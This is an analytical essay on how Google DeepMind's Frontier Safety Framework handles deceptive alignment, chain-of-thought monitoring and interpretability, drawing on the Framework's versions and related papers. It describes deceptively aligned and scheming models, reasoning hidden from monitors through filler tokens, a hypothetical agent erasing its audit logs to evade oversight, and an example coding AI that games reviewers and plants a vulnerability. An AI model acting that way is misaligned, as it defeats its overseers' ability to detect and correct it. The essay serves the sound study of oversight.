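# Interpretability and deceptive alignment in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

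## The Framework, deceptive alignment and interpretability

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published set of rules for identifying and handling severe risks from its most capable AI models. Since February 2025 it has covered models that might deliberately undermine human control. No version names interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does, but a technical paper cited in a footnote from version 3.0 on does. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 mention future research, without specifying what kind, on models whose reasoning a monitor can no longer follow, and version 3.1 removes that mention.

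### How the Framework works

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops its Gemini models. Its Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work on the first version of the Framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented this version as a way to identify dangerous capabilities ahead of time and have safeguards ready for them. It described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with frontier AI safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

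Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website. The right-hand column shows where each one deals with models that act against their overseers.

| Version | Date | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | An item under future work, "Misaligned AI" |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A section on "Deceptive Alignment" |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A section on "Misalignment (Exploratory Approach)" |
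| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | A section on "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" |

Version 3.1 of the Framework was still the latest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) organized its risk assessments by the same kinds of threshold.

Those thresholds are the core of all four versions. Google's researchers identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, then determine the minimum capabilities it would need to play a role in causing that harm. That minimum becomes a Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, a model reached the CCL for autonomy once it could acquire resources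 by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. A model may reach a CCL without showing any tendency to use the capability.

A model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, so Google runs "early warning evaluations", which are designed to detect when a model is approaching the CCL. In version 1.0, the company aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Sixfold growth meant, very roughly, a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Later versions set no fixed intervals. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, with an exception for some low-risk releases. It reassesses a later version of the model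 only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgement of its risk. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, so that they measure what people could build with it as well as what it does unaided.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. Staff judge how near the model is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, consulting outside experts where needed, and decide which safeguards to apply. Version 1.0 contained a fairly firm promise that if safeguards were not ready in time, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests. But in version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the response plan "may involve" a hold.

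Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Deployment safeguards, such as safety training and monitoring, limit what the model does in use. In version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case, an assessable argument that its risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches a TCL, Google assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place, known as residual risk, but does not require a safety case.

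### What deceptive alignment means

The term "deceptive alignment" is older than the Framework and began with a narrower meaning. Training repeatedly adjusts a model so that it scores better on an objective its developers have chosen. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered a trained model that pursues a different goal and can predict that training will alter it if it scores badly. If that goal extends beyond the next adjustment, the model serves it best by scoring well for the time being. In the original sense, deceptive alignment means that such a model behaves as its developers intend only because doing so protects its own goal.

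Their illustration is a robot that starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, at the top left, but its own goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot after each of the first two but not later. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, training leaves its goal unchanged and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knows these rules therefore does best by going to A until training ends.

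Hubinger and colleagues thought deceptive alignment could arise only if a model had a goal that extended across successive updates and some understanding of the objective that training selects for. The model must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training ends or because of its own actions. Under these conditions, good training scores are poor evidence of good aims, since a deceptively aligned model would earn them too.

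Google used the term more broadly. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines deceptive alignment as "the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control over AI systems", and nothing in that definition concerns training. It would cover a model that feigned good behaviour until its release and then disabled its oversight, but also a model that acquired a harmful aim from its instructions after release, or one that never feigned anything. Google did not say how likely any of this was. Version 3.0 (2025) changed the heading to misalignment, which means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend.

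Capability thresholds do not fit this risk easily, because deception depends on a model's aims as well as its abilities. Google therefore set thresholds for the abilities that deception would require. Version 2.0 introduced them as two levels of "instrumental reasoning", or reasoning about means to an end. The abilities are situational awareness, which means working out and using facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth, which means getting around basic oversight. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively". This is looser than the definitions, because a model can reach either level without any deceptive aim. Once a model has these abilities, its overseers need evidence of what it is using them for, and Google turned to the model's written reasoning.

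### Why developers read the chain of thought

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can act as a monitor that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags signs of trouble. The developer can then block the response or examine it more closely.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for doing so in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with some forty authors, eleven of them at Google DeepMind. Part of their argument rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer produces each word or fragment of a word by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain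 of thought, which acts as working memory and which people can read by default. Models also tend to reason in writing even when the task does not force them to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the reasoning of models that were about to misbehave.

This check on deception is easy to apply in one respect, because the text already exists in ordinary language and nobody has to decode the model's internal workings first. But Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe the computing needed to run powerful text monitors as a substantial burden, and suggest that this is one likely reason why developers had not applied them to some of the agents involved in recent incidents.

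The more serious weakness is that a model may not write down all of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place inside the model, and that future models may learn to disguise what they write. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested whether models can do useful computation that does not appear in their written reasoning. They had 13 leading models answer puzzles without writing out any reasoning, and placed filler before the answer, such as a fixed list of animal names. The filler carried no information about the puzzle, yet it raised accuracy by as much as 13 percentage points. It also allowed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to make its answers satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition with no loss of accuracy on the main task. This shows that a model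 can pursue a second objective without leaving any readable trace of it, although the tasks were artificial and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would get real misbehaviour past a monitor.

### Looking at the activations

Interpretability researchers study a model's computation directly. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which are used to compute the output. People can't understand these numbers just by reading them, so researchers look for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as the topic of a passage or whether the model treats a statement as false.

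A probe is one of the simplest tools for this. It is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. To build a probe for lies, researchers gather transcripts in which they know which statements are lies, record the model's activations on each statement, and fit a formula that separates the lies from the honest statements. For a linear probe, the formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for lies and low for honest statements. The researchers can then apply the probe to unlabelled transcripts.

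Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two experimental models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them did have it. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts had the same structure and contained the same denial, so the text alone could not show which model was lying. The probe, which read the models' activations, scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time. At the cut-off the researchers had set beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. It was more elaborate than a linear probe, using a small network to read several layers and many positions in the text at once, and the researchers trained it on about 153,000 transcripts.

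That result is directly relevant to the gap in the Framework. The safeguard Google proposed in version 2.0 relies on written reasoning, so it loses its value if a model can deceive without writing anything incriminating. A probe might still detect the deception because it does not depend on written reasoning.

It is less clear how far anyone could rely on a probe. The one in *Telling FIBS* detects statements that the model takes to be false, so it does not cover answers that are true but misleading. In tests on AI agents with a hidden side task, it scored 98.7% on the same measure as before, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. But the text monitors saw only the agent's actions, so the tests do not show whether a probe can match a monitor that also reads the chain of thought. Smaller experiments have had mixed results. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that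 linear probes could spot deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy in the best case but did no better than chance on the smallest models. It also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that encoded deception, depending on the model. Consistent with this, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concluded that probes pick up accidental features of their training data and that deception takes too many forms for a single universal probe to be easy to build.

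The idea of checking a model's aims by examining its internal workings is as old as the term deceptive alignment. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting models this way but judged it out of reach, mainly because interpretability tools were too limited. Six years later Korbak and colleagues still thought that turning interpretability into reliable tools for overseeing models would take "further research breakthroughs". Rohin Shah, a senior author of that paper, was one of the five people who developed version 2.0 of the Framework, and similar caution may explain why the word "interpretability" does not appear in the Framework. In its 2025 announcement of that version, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind wrote that it did not expect automated monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term if models became much stronger at instrumental reasoning. It encouraged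 research into other safeguards but did not name any.

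## Version 2.0, February 2025: two levels of instrumental reasoning

Google wrote version 1.0 mainly about misuse. Even its autonomy threshold concerned people misusing a model that could act by itself. The only sentence on misaligned AI came at the end, in a list of topics that future versions might cover, next to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. Google wrote that protecting against systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require additions to the Framework, including new evaluations and "control mitigations", which are safeguards that should still work if the model tries to get around them. The word "interpretability" does not appear in the text or footnotes.

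Part of the explanation may be that Google treated alignment as a separate programme. Dragan and colleagues presented the Framework in 2024 as a complement to the company's research on training models to follow human values. The document may also have been less developed than the plans of Google's own researchers. The week before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the AI governance writer Zach Stein-Perlman suggested in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that Google DeepMind might have rushed the text out for the summit. Stein-Perlman had heard, but could not show, that the safety team had "better and more detailed plans".

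By February 2025 several developers had released models that reason at length in writing before they answer. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, told Semafor (*Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025) that these models and the spread of AI agents meant safety tests and safeguards had to change too. His colleague Helen King said the models' written reasoning might give people more insight into how they operate, and compared it to "a school exam when you have to explain your thinking". The comparison also suggests a weakness, since a pupil can write down working that is not how they reached the answer. Google nevertheless centred its approach to deception in version 2.0 on written reasoning.

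### The two definitions

Google called the new section on deceptive alignment exploratory. It is about a page and a half long, and its main content is a table of two thresholds with a safeguard for each, summarized below. A scratchpad is a space where a model writes out its reasoning.

| Threshold | Definition | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | The model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | An automated monitor that looks for illicit use of these abilities in the chain of thought, for high-stakes deployments where the model poses a significant risk to human control |
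| Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | The model has enough of both abilities that Google "cannot detect or rule out" this risk even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including scratchpads | "Future work: We are actively researching approaches" to models at this level |

The phrase "cannot rule out" sets a cautious standard, because a model reaches Level 1 as soon as Google is unable to show that it lacks the necessary abilities, even if nobody has caught it misbehaving. But Google did not say how much situational awareness or stealth is "enough", or when a loss of control becomes significant. Some other thresholds in the document are more exact. One for AI research involves progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice the rate, and one for cyberattacks involves cutting an attacker's costs at least tenfold. For deceptive alignment, the people who design the tests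 have to set the threshold themselves, as Google's researchers later did with a set of stealth and situational awareness challenges.

The monitoring requirement is also weaker than it appears in the table. Google wrote that it believed monitoring a model's explicit reasoning was "an effective mitigation" at Level 1, but in its general account of safeguards it wrote only that automated monitoring "may be applied". It also did not define a high-stakes deployment. Google recommended a level of security against theft of the model's weights for each misuse threshold, but not for either level of instrumental reasoning.

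The two levels partly replaced the autonomy threshold from version 1.0. Google explained in a footnote that it had removed autonomy as a separate area because the misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk. But the new levels measure something different, so a model that could acquire resources and copy itself onto rented computers, but was bad at hiding, would have met the old threshold and might not meet the new ones.

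### From inability to monitoring

Google expected to handle deceptive alignment much as it handled misuse, with a safety case for each risk. The safety case would have to show that the risk was low enough for deployment "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". This assumption is demanding, but it means developers do not have to find out what the model is trying to do.

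*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI typically use: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). Google used inability and control in version 2.0 and left out alignment. That choice helps explain why interpretability is missing from the plan, because its most obvious use would be to provide evidence about a model's aims, and Google's two arguments don't depend on such evidence.

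Google first relies on an inability argument. A model that falls short of Level 1 could not substantially undermine human control even if it tried, and capability tests provide the evidence. Once a model is too capable for this argument, Google relies on control instead, and must show that an automated monitor would catch the model's malicious behaviour. It must also check the monitor in a "control evaluation", a red-teaming exercise in which testers play the adversary and try to get harmful behaviour past the safeguards.

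The logic is easy to set out. Let I be the claim that the model is incapable of substantially undermining control, and M the claim that tested monitoring would catch it if it tried. The safety case succeeds if I or M is true:

- Below Level 1, I holds.
- At Level 1, I fails but M holds.
- At Level 2, I and M both fail.

Google said it considers a model to have reached Level 2 once automated monitoring is no longer adequate or can no longer pass a control evaluation. A model below Level 1 therefore cannot be at Level 2. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, listed both levels as "not reached".

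Level 2 therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, which makes it an unusual threshold. Google generally defines a CCL by what a model could do without safeguards. Level 1 fits that definition, but Level 2 concerns what happens with a safeguard already in place. If Google changed its training methods and a model's written reasoning became harder to read, the monitor might fail its control evaluation. That would put the model at Level 2 even if it was no better at deception than before. A better monitor could bring the same model back to Level 1. This dependence is easy to miss because the definition in the table mentions only the model's abilities.

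It also means that Google could not simply have listed monitoring again as the safeguard for Level 2, because by definition no monitor of the model's outputs is good enough at that level. Any solution would have to restrict what the model can do, give grounds for trusting its aims, or draw on evidence other than its outputs, as a probe would. Google's wording allows for such a tool but doesn't indicate that anyone planned to use one.

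The strength of the monitoring argument depends on assumptions that Google did not state explicitly. Stelling and colleagues suggest several, including that the chain of thought faithfully reflects the model's reasoning, that the red team is skilled enough, and that the monitor, itself an AI system, does not collude with the model it is watching. The filler experiments by Baherwani and colleagues cast some doubt on the first assumption.

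### A hypothetical model

In a hypothetical case, a programming agent works on a company's servers and has access to the software that records its actions. Testers instruct an early version to switch off the recording without anyone noticing. It either fails to find the right file or leaves obvious traces, and it does no better on similar tasks. Google can then argue that this model could not seriously undermine human control even if it tried, and the section on deceptive alignment requires nothing further.

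A more capable version finds the file, works out who reads the records and when, and deletes only the lines that would give it away. It also succeeds at enough of the other tasks that the testers can no longer rule out serious harm, so it has reached Level 1. Google applies a monitor to the model's chain of thought wherever the model works on important systems. In the control evaluation, a red team has the model attempt sabotage 1,000 times while trying to conceal its plans, and the monitor catches 990.

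Google set no minimum detection rate in version 2.0, so the safety case would have to show why catching 990 of 1,000 attempts was enough. Missing ten might be acceptable if each could do only minor damage before a person noticed, but not if a single success let the model permanently disable the monitor.

A third version of the model writes down much less of its planning, and what it does write looks like ordinary programming. The monitor now catches 600 of 1,000 sabotage attempts, and Google's engineers cannot improve it. Google's approach depends on the inability and monitoring arguments, and neither works any longer, so the model is at Level 2. It may still be entirely well behaved outside the tests, where nobody has told it to sabotage anything.

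For this third version, the table lists only research. The general rules of version 2.0 would still apply, so Google would draw up a response plan, and a body such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council would review it. The plan might include halting deployment or development. Neither those rules nor the table specifies a safeguard for this model.

### The promise of further research

In the main text of version 2.0, Google wrote that further safeguards "may be warranted" once monitoring stopped working, and that developing them was "an area of active research". It repeated the point in the table and in the "Future Work" list at the end of the document, under the heading "Deceptive alignment approach beyond automated monitoring". The list goes slightly further, because Google introduced it as issues it aimed to address in future versions of the Framework. A reader could reasonably expect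 a later version to contain something for Level 2.

In its announcement the same day, Google DeepMind called its approach "industry leading" and wrote that it was already "actively undertaking" such research. Its doubt that monitoring would suffice in the long term implied that it expected further progress in models' instrumental reasoning to make the only safeguard it had proposed inadequate.

The promise contains very little that anyone could check. Google did not name a method, and the word "interpretability" appears nowhere in version 2.0, including its 14 footnotes. "Approaches" could equally have meant interpretability, new training methods or tighter limits on what a model can access. Google gave no deadline, budget or number of staff, and it set no test for a new safeguard beyond the general requirement for a safety case. The AGI Safety Council was to review the Framework's implementation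 periodically, but Google named no person or team responsible for finding an answer to Level 2.

This partly reflects how Google chose to write about open problems. It used almost the same sentence for the wider social effects of AI that speeds up AI research, saying it was "actively researching appropriate responses". Such a statement is true as long as anyone at the company is working on the problem, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the work is close to success, has run into difficulty or involves more than a handful of people.

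Outside commentators noticed the missing safeguard. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines aim to stop systems from outsmarting humans*, reported that the company was still working on solutions for models that might find ways around monitoring. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), which compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed Google DeepMind's safeguards against misalignment as safety fine-tuning, chain-of-thought monitoring and, in quotation marks, "future work".

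### The case for and against the wording

In Google's defence, nobody had solved this problem, and the company described the conditions under which monitoring would fail and admitted that it had no replacement. If it had stopped at Level 1, readers might have assumed that monitoring would always work. Naming interpretability as the answer might have given false reassurance, because the available tools were so unreliable. A defined threshold is also useful without a solution, because testers can look for signs that a model is approaching it and outside researchers know which problem needs work.

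Google DeepMind also compares reasonably well with other developers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For Google, they mainly assessed version 3.0, which words the Level 2 entry the same way as version 2.0. Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of the companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%. Google DeepMind scored 22%, second to OpenAI at 30%. Stelling and colleagues also commended Google DeepMind for breaking loss of control down into measurable abilities, and accepted that the lack of concrete safeguards across the industry might reflect "reasonable uncertainty" about what would work. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company could be doing better or worse in practice.

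Other companies had left similar gaps. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* reported that Anthropic had set capability thresholds that called for its "ASL-4" safeguards, which were to be stricter than those it then used, but had not yet defined them. The same comparison found that OpenAI's safeguards were closer to aspirations than concrete actions. For example, it described making a model robust to attempts to bypass its safety training as "a goal, not a plan".

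But version 2.0 also falls short of Google's own standard. Its first page lists the core components of any such framework, including preparing mitigation plans before models reach the relevant capability levels. Version 2.0 has no such plan for Level 2. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 25% for the credibility of its plans to develop safeguards of this kind, the same score as OpenAI and Anthropic. They objected that the company did not explain how it would develop the safeguards, or say whether they had to be ready before a model came within some distance of the threshold. Without that information, they argued, outsiders cannot judge how well prepared a company is.

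In a comment when version 2.0 appeared, Stein-Perlman welcomed the inclusion of deceptive alignment, monitoring and control evaluations, but found the document as a whole "not very commitment-y", citing phrases such as "we intend to evaluate" and "we aim to share" from other parts of the text. The Level 2 entry is weaker than either phrase, because it describes research already under way, not what Google intends to do with a model that reaches the threshold.

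Scientific uncertainty is a good reason for not naming a technical solution in early 2025, but a less convincing one for offering no interim response. Even without a breakthrough in interpretability, Google could have committed to keeping a Level 2 model away from critical systems, or limiting it to a small group of users inside the company, until a new safeguard had passed a control evaluation.

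Google had done something close to this in version 1.0. Its strictest deployment level was for cases where nobody should be able to access a dangerous capability, and Google admitted that the technical means of achieving this were "an open research problem". The same entry also listed "highly restricted and monitored internal use, alongside high security". Google had not yet assigned that level to any particular capability, and monitoring would be of limited value against a Level 2 model. The restrictions on use and the high security could still have applied to such a model, but the Level 2 entry included neither.

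## The April 2025 technical paper that names interpretability

Two months after version 2.0, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper that discusses interpretability by name and at length. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) announced it on 2 April 2025 in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. The 145-page paper has 30 authors, including Rohin Shah, who helped develop version 2.0, and Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Four Flynn, who co-wrote Google's announcements of other versions. It is therefore good evidence of what the company's researchers were considering when Google promised "approaches" to Level 2 models, although its section on interpretability does not mention the Framework's levels.

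Shah and colleagues considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they found it plausible that someone would build such a system by 2030. Because that left so little time, they prioritised safeguards that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. That preference did not favour interpretability, which they thought still needed heavy investment in "basic science".

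The April 2025 paper names deceptive alignment as the risk of greatest concern. It defines a deceptively aligned system as one that deliberately disempowers people to achieve a long-term goal it knows its developers do not want. Version 2.0 of the Framework did not require a long-term goal. The paper's definition is still broader than the original from 2019, because the system need not have pretended to be aligned during training. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, objected that it would even cover a model that attacked people openly.

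The paper's example is an AI system that writes software and is rewarded for each code change that human reviewers accept. It learns to pursue accepted changes rather than good code, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less oversight. It then secretly adds a vulnerability that lets it release code without review.

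### Two lines of defence

Shah and colleagues would first try to train a model that does not have such a goal. But people can only reward good behaviour if they can recognize it, and a very capable model may produce work that nobody can easily check. They therefore proposed "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. In a debate, for example, two copies of a model try to expose flaws in each other's answers in front of a human judge. If the coding system hid a subtle bug, its opponent would have a reason to point it out, and the judge could then mark the work down.

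The developers would use these judgements to train the model. They would also search for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly and train it on those, since a model that does well on ordinary tasks can fail on rare ones.

The other line of defence is designed for the case where training has failed. Shah and colleagues borrowed from computer security and suggested treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working against the company. The coding system might be allowed to read the internet but write to only a few approved sites. A monitor that needs little compute would check everything the system did and pass suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that needs more. If the monitors found something worrying, the developers could replace the action with one from a more trusted model, order a detailed audit or, in an extreme case, shut the system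 down.

Version 2.0 of the Framework mainly takes this second approach, because its safety case had to hold even if the model was trying to undermine human control. The paper is broader, since most of the misalignment work it describes aims to produce a model that would not try to undermine that control.

Shah and colleagues classed interpretability as an "enabler", something that makes the other safeguards work better, rather than a separate line of defence. They put better estimates of a model's uncertainty and safer ways of designing AI systems in the same category. If interpretability research failed, Google DeepMind could still train its models with human feedback, restrict their access and monitor what they did, but it would know less about why they behaved as they did.

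### Six uses for interpretability

The paper describes six ways interpretability could help with misalignment. They differ greatly in how much researchers would have to trust the results.

| Use | What researchers would do | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluations | Examine a finished model for hidden aims before release | Any is useful, but a safety case needs high confidence |
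| Faithful reasoning | Check whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer | Any is useful, though higher is better |
| Debugging failures | Look for the mechanism behind misbehaviour that someone has already seen | Low |
| Monitoring | Watch a model's activations while it is in use | Low for a cheap first check, high for a very reliable monitor |
| Red teaming | Use information about the model's internals to find inputs that make it fail | Low |
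| Amplified oversight | Give human judges extra information, such as which claims the model is least sure of | The method must be hard for the model to fool |

Debugging and red teaming are realistic in the near term because a wrong lead does little harm. If researchers use an interpretability tool to form a hypothesis about why a model failed, they can test it in other ways. Shah and colleagues cited a 2022 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which highlighting the words that most affected a model's output cut the time people needed to find failures by 35%.

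Probes also make it possible to monitor models with little extra compute. In their section on misuse, Shah and colleagues listed probes first among the techniques for detecting people who try to get dangerous help from a model. A probe takes little compute to run because it reads useful activations that the main model has already produced. Developers can also retrain it quickly and make it more or less strict. Google later added probes to its production systems, a complex change that affected many parts of its infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) credits the Framework with helping the company do this. The passage is about severe risks in general, so it does not show that Google uses probes against deceptive alignment.

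Checking whether written reasoning is faithful would directly support the chain-of-thought monitoring in version 2.0. Shah and colleagues wrote that if researchers could make a model's reasoning fully faithful, overseers could look for deception there and would no longer need to inspect the model's internals. They thought a simple probe might detect some unfaithful reasoning. But researchers need examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning to train and test such a tool, and the two are hard to tell apart outside artificial settings.

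The most ambitious use of interpretability is to evaluate alignment. The coding system in the example would pass ordinary tests because it behaves well whenever it expects a reviewer to notice misbehavior. But honest work and work meant only to look honest should come from different computations, and a thorough examination of the model might reveal the difference. In the strongest version of this idea, called enumerative safety, researchers would list every concept the model represents and check that none is dangerous.

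One way to attempt this is dictionary learning, which breaks a model's activations into simpler parts:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here, h is the list of activations at one point in the model, each d is a fixed pattern from a learned "dictionary", and each c measures how strongly that pattern is present. The method keeps most c values at zero, which is meant to make each remaining pattern match a concept that people can recognize.

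The formula is only approximate, and a dangerous concept could be in the part it leaves out. Researchers may also misread the patterns they find. A chatbot needs to represent how its words affect a user's beliefs to explain anything well, so a pattern related to persuasion is not evidence that it is manipulating anyone. Shah and colleagues considered enumerative safety "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques".

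### How far the researchers trusted the methods

Shah and colleagues rated seven families of interpretability technique by how much confidence their results deserve. They rated five low, including probes and dictionary learning, and two medium. The medium-rated techniques were component attribution, in which researchers alter part of a model and measure the effect on its behaviour, and circuit analysis, which uses such experiments to work out the steps of a computation. Reading an algorithm directly from a model's weights could in principle give very high confidence, but researchers had done this mainly for small or toy models, and Shah and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale.

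Probes scored low because a standard probe shows only a correlation, and what it detects may play no part in the model's decision to lie. The paper cites a similar problem with a method from Burns and colleagues, who tried to find a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They searched for a pattern that treated each statement and its negation consistently. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) then showed that arbitrary features could also meet this requirement, and that in practice the probes picked out whatever was most prominent in the data.

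Other tests had mixed results too. In an "auditing game" run by Marks and colleagues (2025), one team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams tried to discover it using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and training data analysis. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. This is weak support for using interpretability to check for deception, although a developer such as Google would have the training data for its own models.

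Shah and colleagues were much more optimistic in one passage on guiding models' behaviour, where they wrote that existing interpretability methods were "more than sufficient to provide meaningful information and transparency". They cited probes that were at least 95% accurate in conversations where the model had an incentive to lie. But in their summary they called interpretability research "still quite nascent" and wrote that it had not yet made it possible to check for models that only appear aligned.

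Both statements can be true, because a probe with 95% accuracy could be a good first filter but a poor basis for declaring that a model has no deceptive aims. Suppose a model makes 100,000 statements, of which 100 are lies, and the probe is right 95% of the time about both lies and honest statements. It would catch 95 of the lies but also flag 4,995 honest statements, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. It would still reduce the material for a more careful monitor by about 95%.

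### Whether a safety case depends on interpretability

For current models, Shah and colleagues relied on the same inability and control arguments as version 2.0, neither of which depends on interpretability. They warned that the inability argument "may stop applying soon" and expected both arguments to eventually be insufficient for highly capable systems.

They sketched several arguments that might replace them, all of which need much more research. One would rest on the incentives in training, and another on how the model behaves in realistic traps that offer it a chance to misbehave. Only a safety case based on "understanding" depends on interpretability, because researchers would have to analyse the finished model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe without testing every possible input. Shah and colleagues wrote that they were "currently far from any such safety case".

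Interpretability could contribute earlier by improving the monitors in a control argument. Shah and colleagues wrote that monitors should generally use "any and all sources of useful information, including model internals". Testers can measure how many sabotage attempts a monitor with a probe catches, just as they would for a monitor that reads text, without needing a complete account of how the model works.

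This is the most plausible link between the paper and Level 2, where monitoring a model's outputs is no longer enough. But such a probe would be hard to test. Red teams usually instruct or train a model to misbehave, and its activations may then differ from those of a model that misbehaves without being made to, so a probe that caught nearly every staged attempt might miss a real one.

### The danger of training against the tools

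Mowshowitz praised Google for publishing such a detailed plan but thought that the work on interpretability "does not answer the key questions" and that a safety case based on understanding was little more than a wish for good luck. Mowshowitz also objected more specifically that several of the proposed uses came close to "The Most Forbidden Technique", meaning training a model on the results of the tools used to inspect it.

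A lie-detecting probe illustrates the problem. If developers penalize a model whenever the probe fires, the model can improve its score either by lying less or by representing its lies in a way the probe does not detect. The probe stops firing in both cases, so developers can no longer use it to tell which has happened.

Shah and colleagues were aware of this. They recommended using different techniques to train a model and to check it afterwards, and acknowledged that training against interpretability methods makes those methods untrustworthy as a check. But they also considered two uses that involve such training. In amplified oversight, information from inside the model could influence the judgements used to train it. Developers might also train the model against an interpretability-based measure to make its written reasoning more faithful, but the model would have to be unable to score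 well on that measure without reasoning more faithfully.

Mowshowitz's concern is therefore justified, but it does not apply to all of interpretability, because a developer could keep some tools out of training and save them for the final evaluation. The paper says only that this "may be prudent". A company that had promised to use interpretability as a safeguard would need a firmer rule about which tools to set aside.

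### A research agenda in a footnote

Shah and colleagues stressed that their approach was a "research agenda" with many unsolved problems. They wrote that Google puts its misuse strategy into practice through the Framework, but did not say the same of their misalignment strategy when they summarized it. Google DeepMind still kept the paper and the Framework separate in July 2026, listing the paper under "Technical planning" and the Framework under "Frontier Safety".

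Some readers doubted that even the company's plans would bind it. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review suspected that AI companies regard such documents as "nice-sounding non-binding PR", even if the researchers who write them are sincere. Another replied that an official paper can still have influence by encouraging governments to take seriously ideas they might otherwise dismiss as science fiction. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post about the paper liked the plan but thought the main constraint was whether the company's leaders would accept "moderately costly" measures. Replies defending the paper in these discussions addressed sudden jumps in AI capabilities and debate as a form of oversight, but not whether Google would follow the plan.

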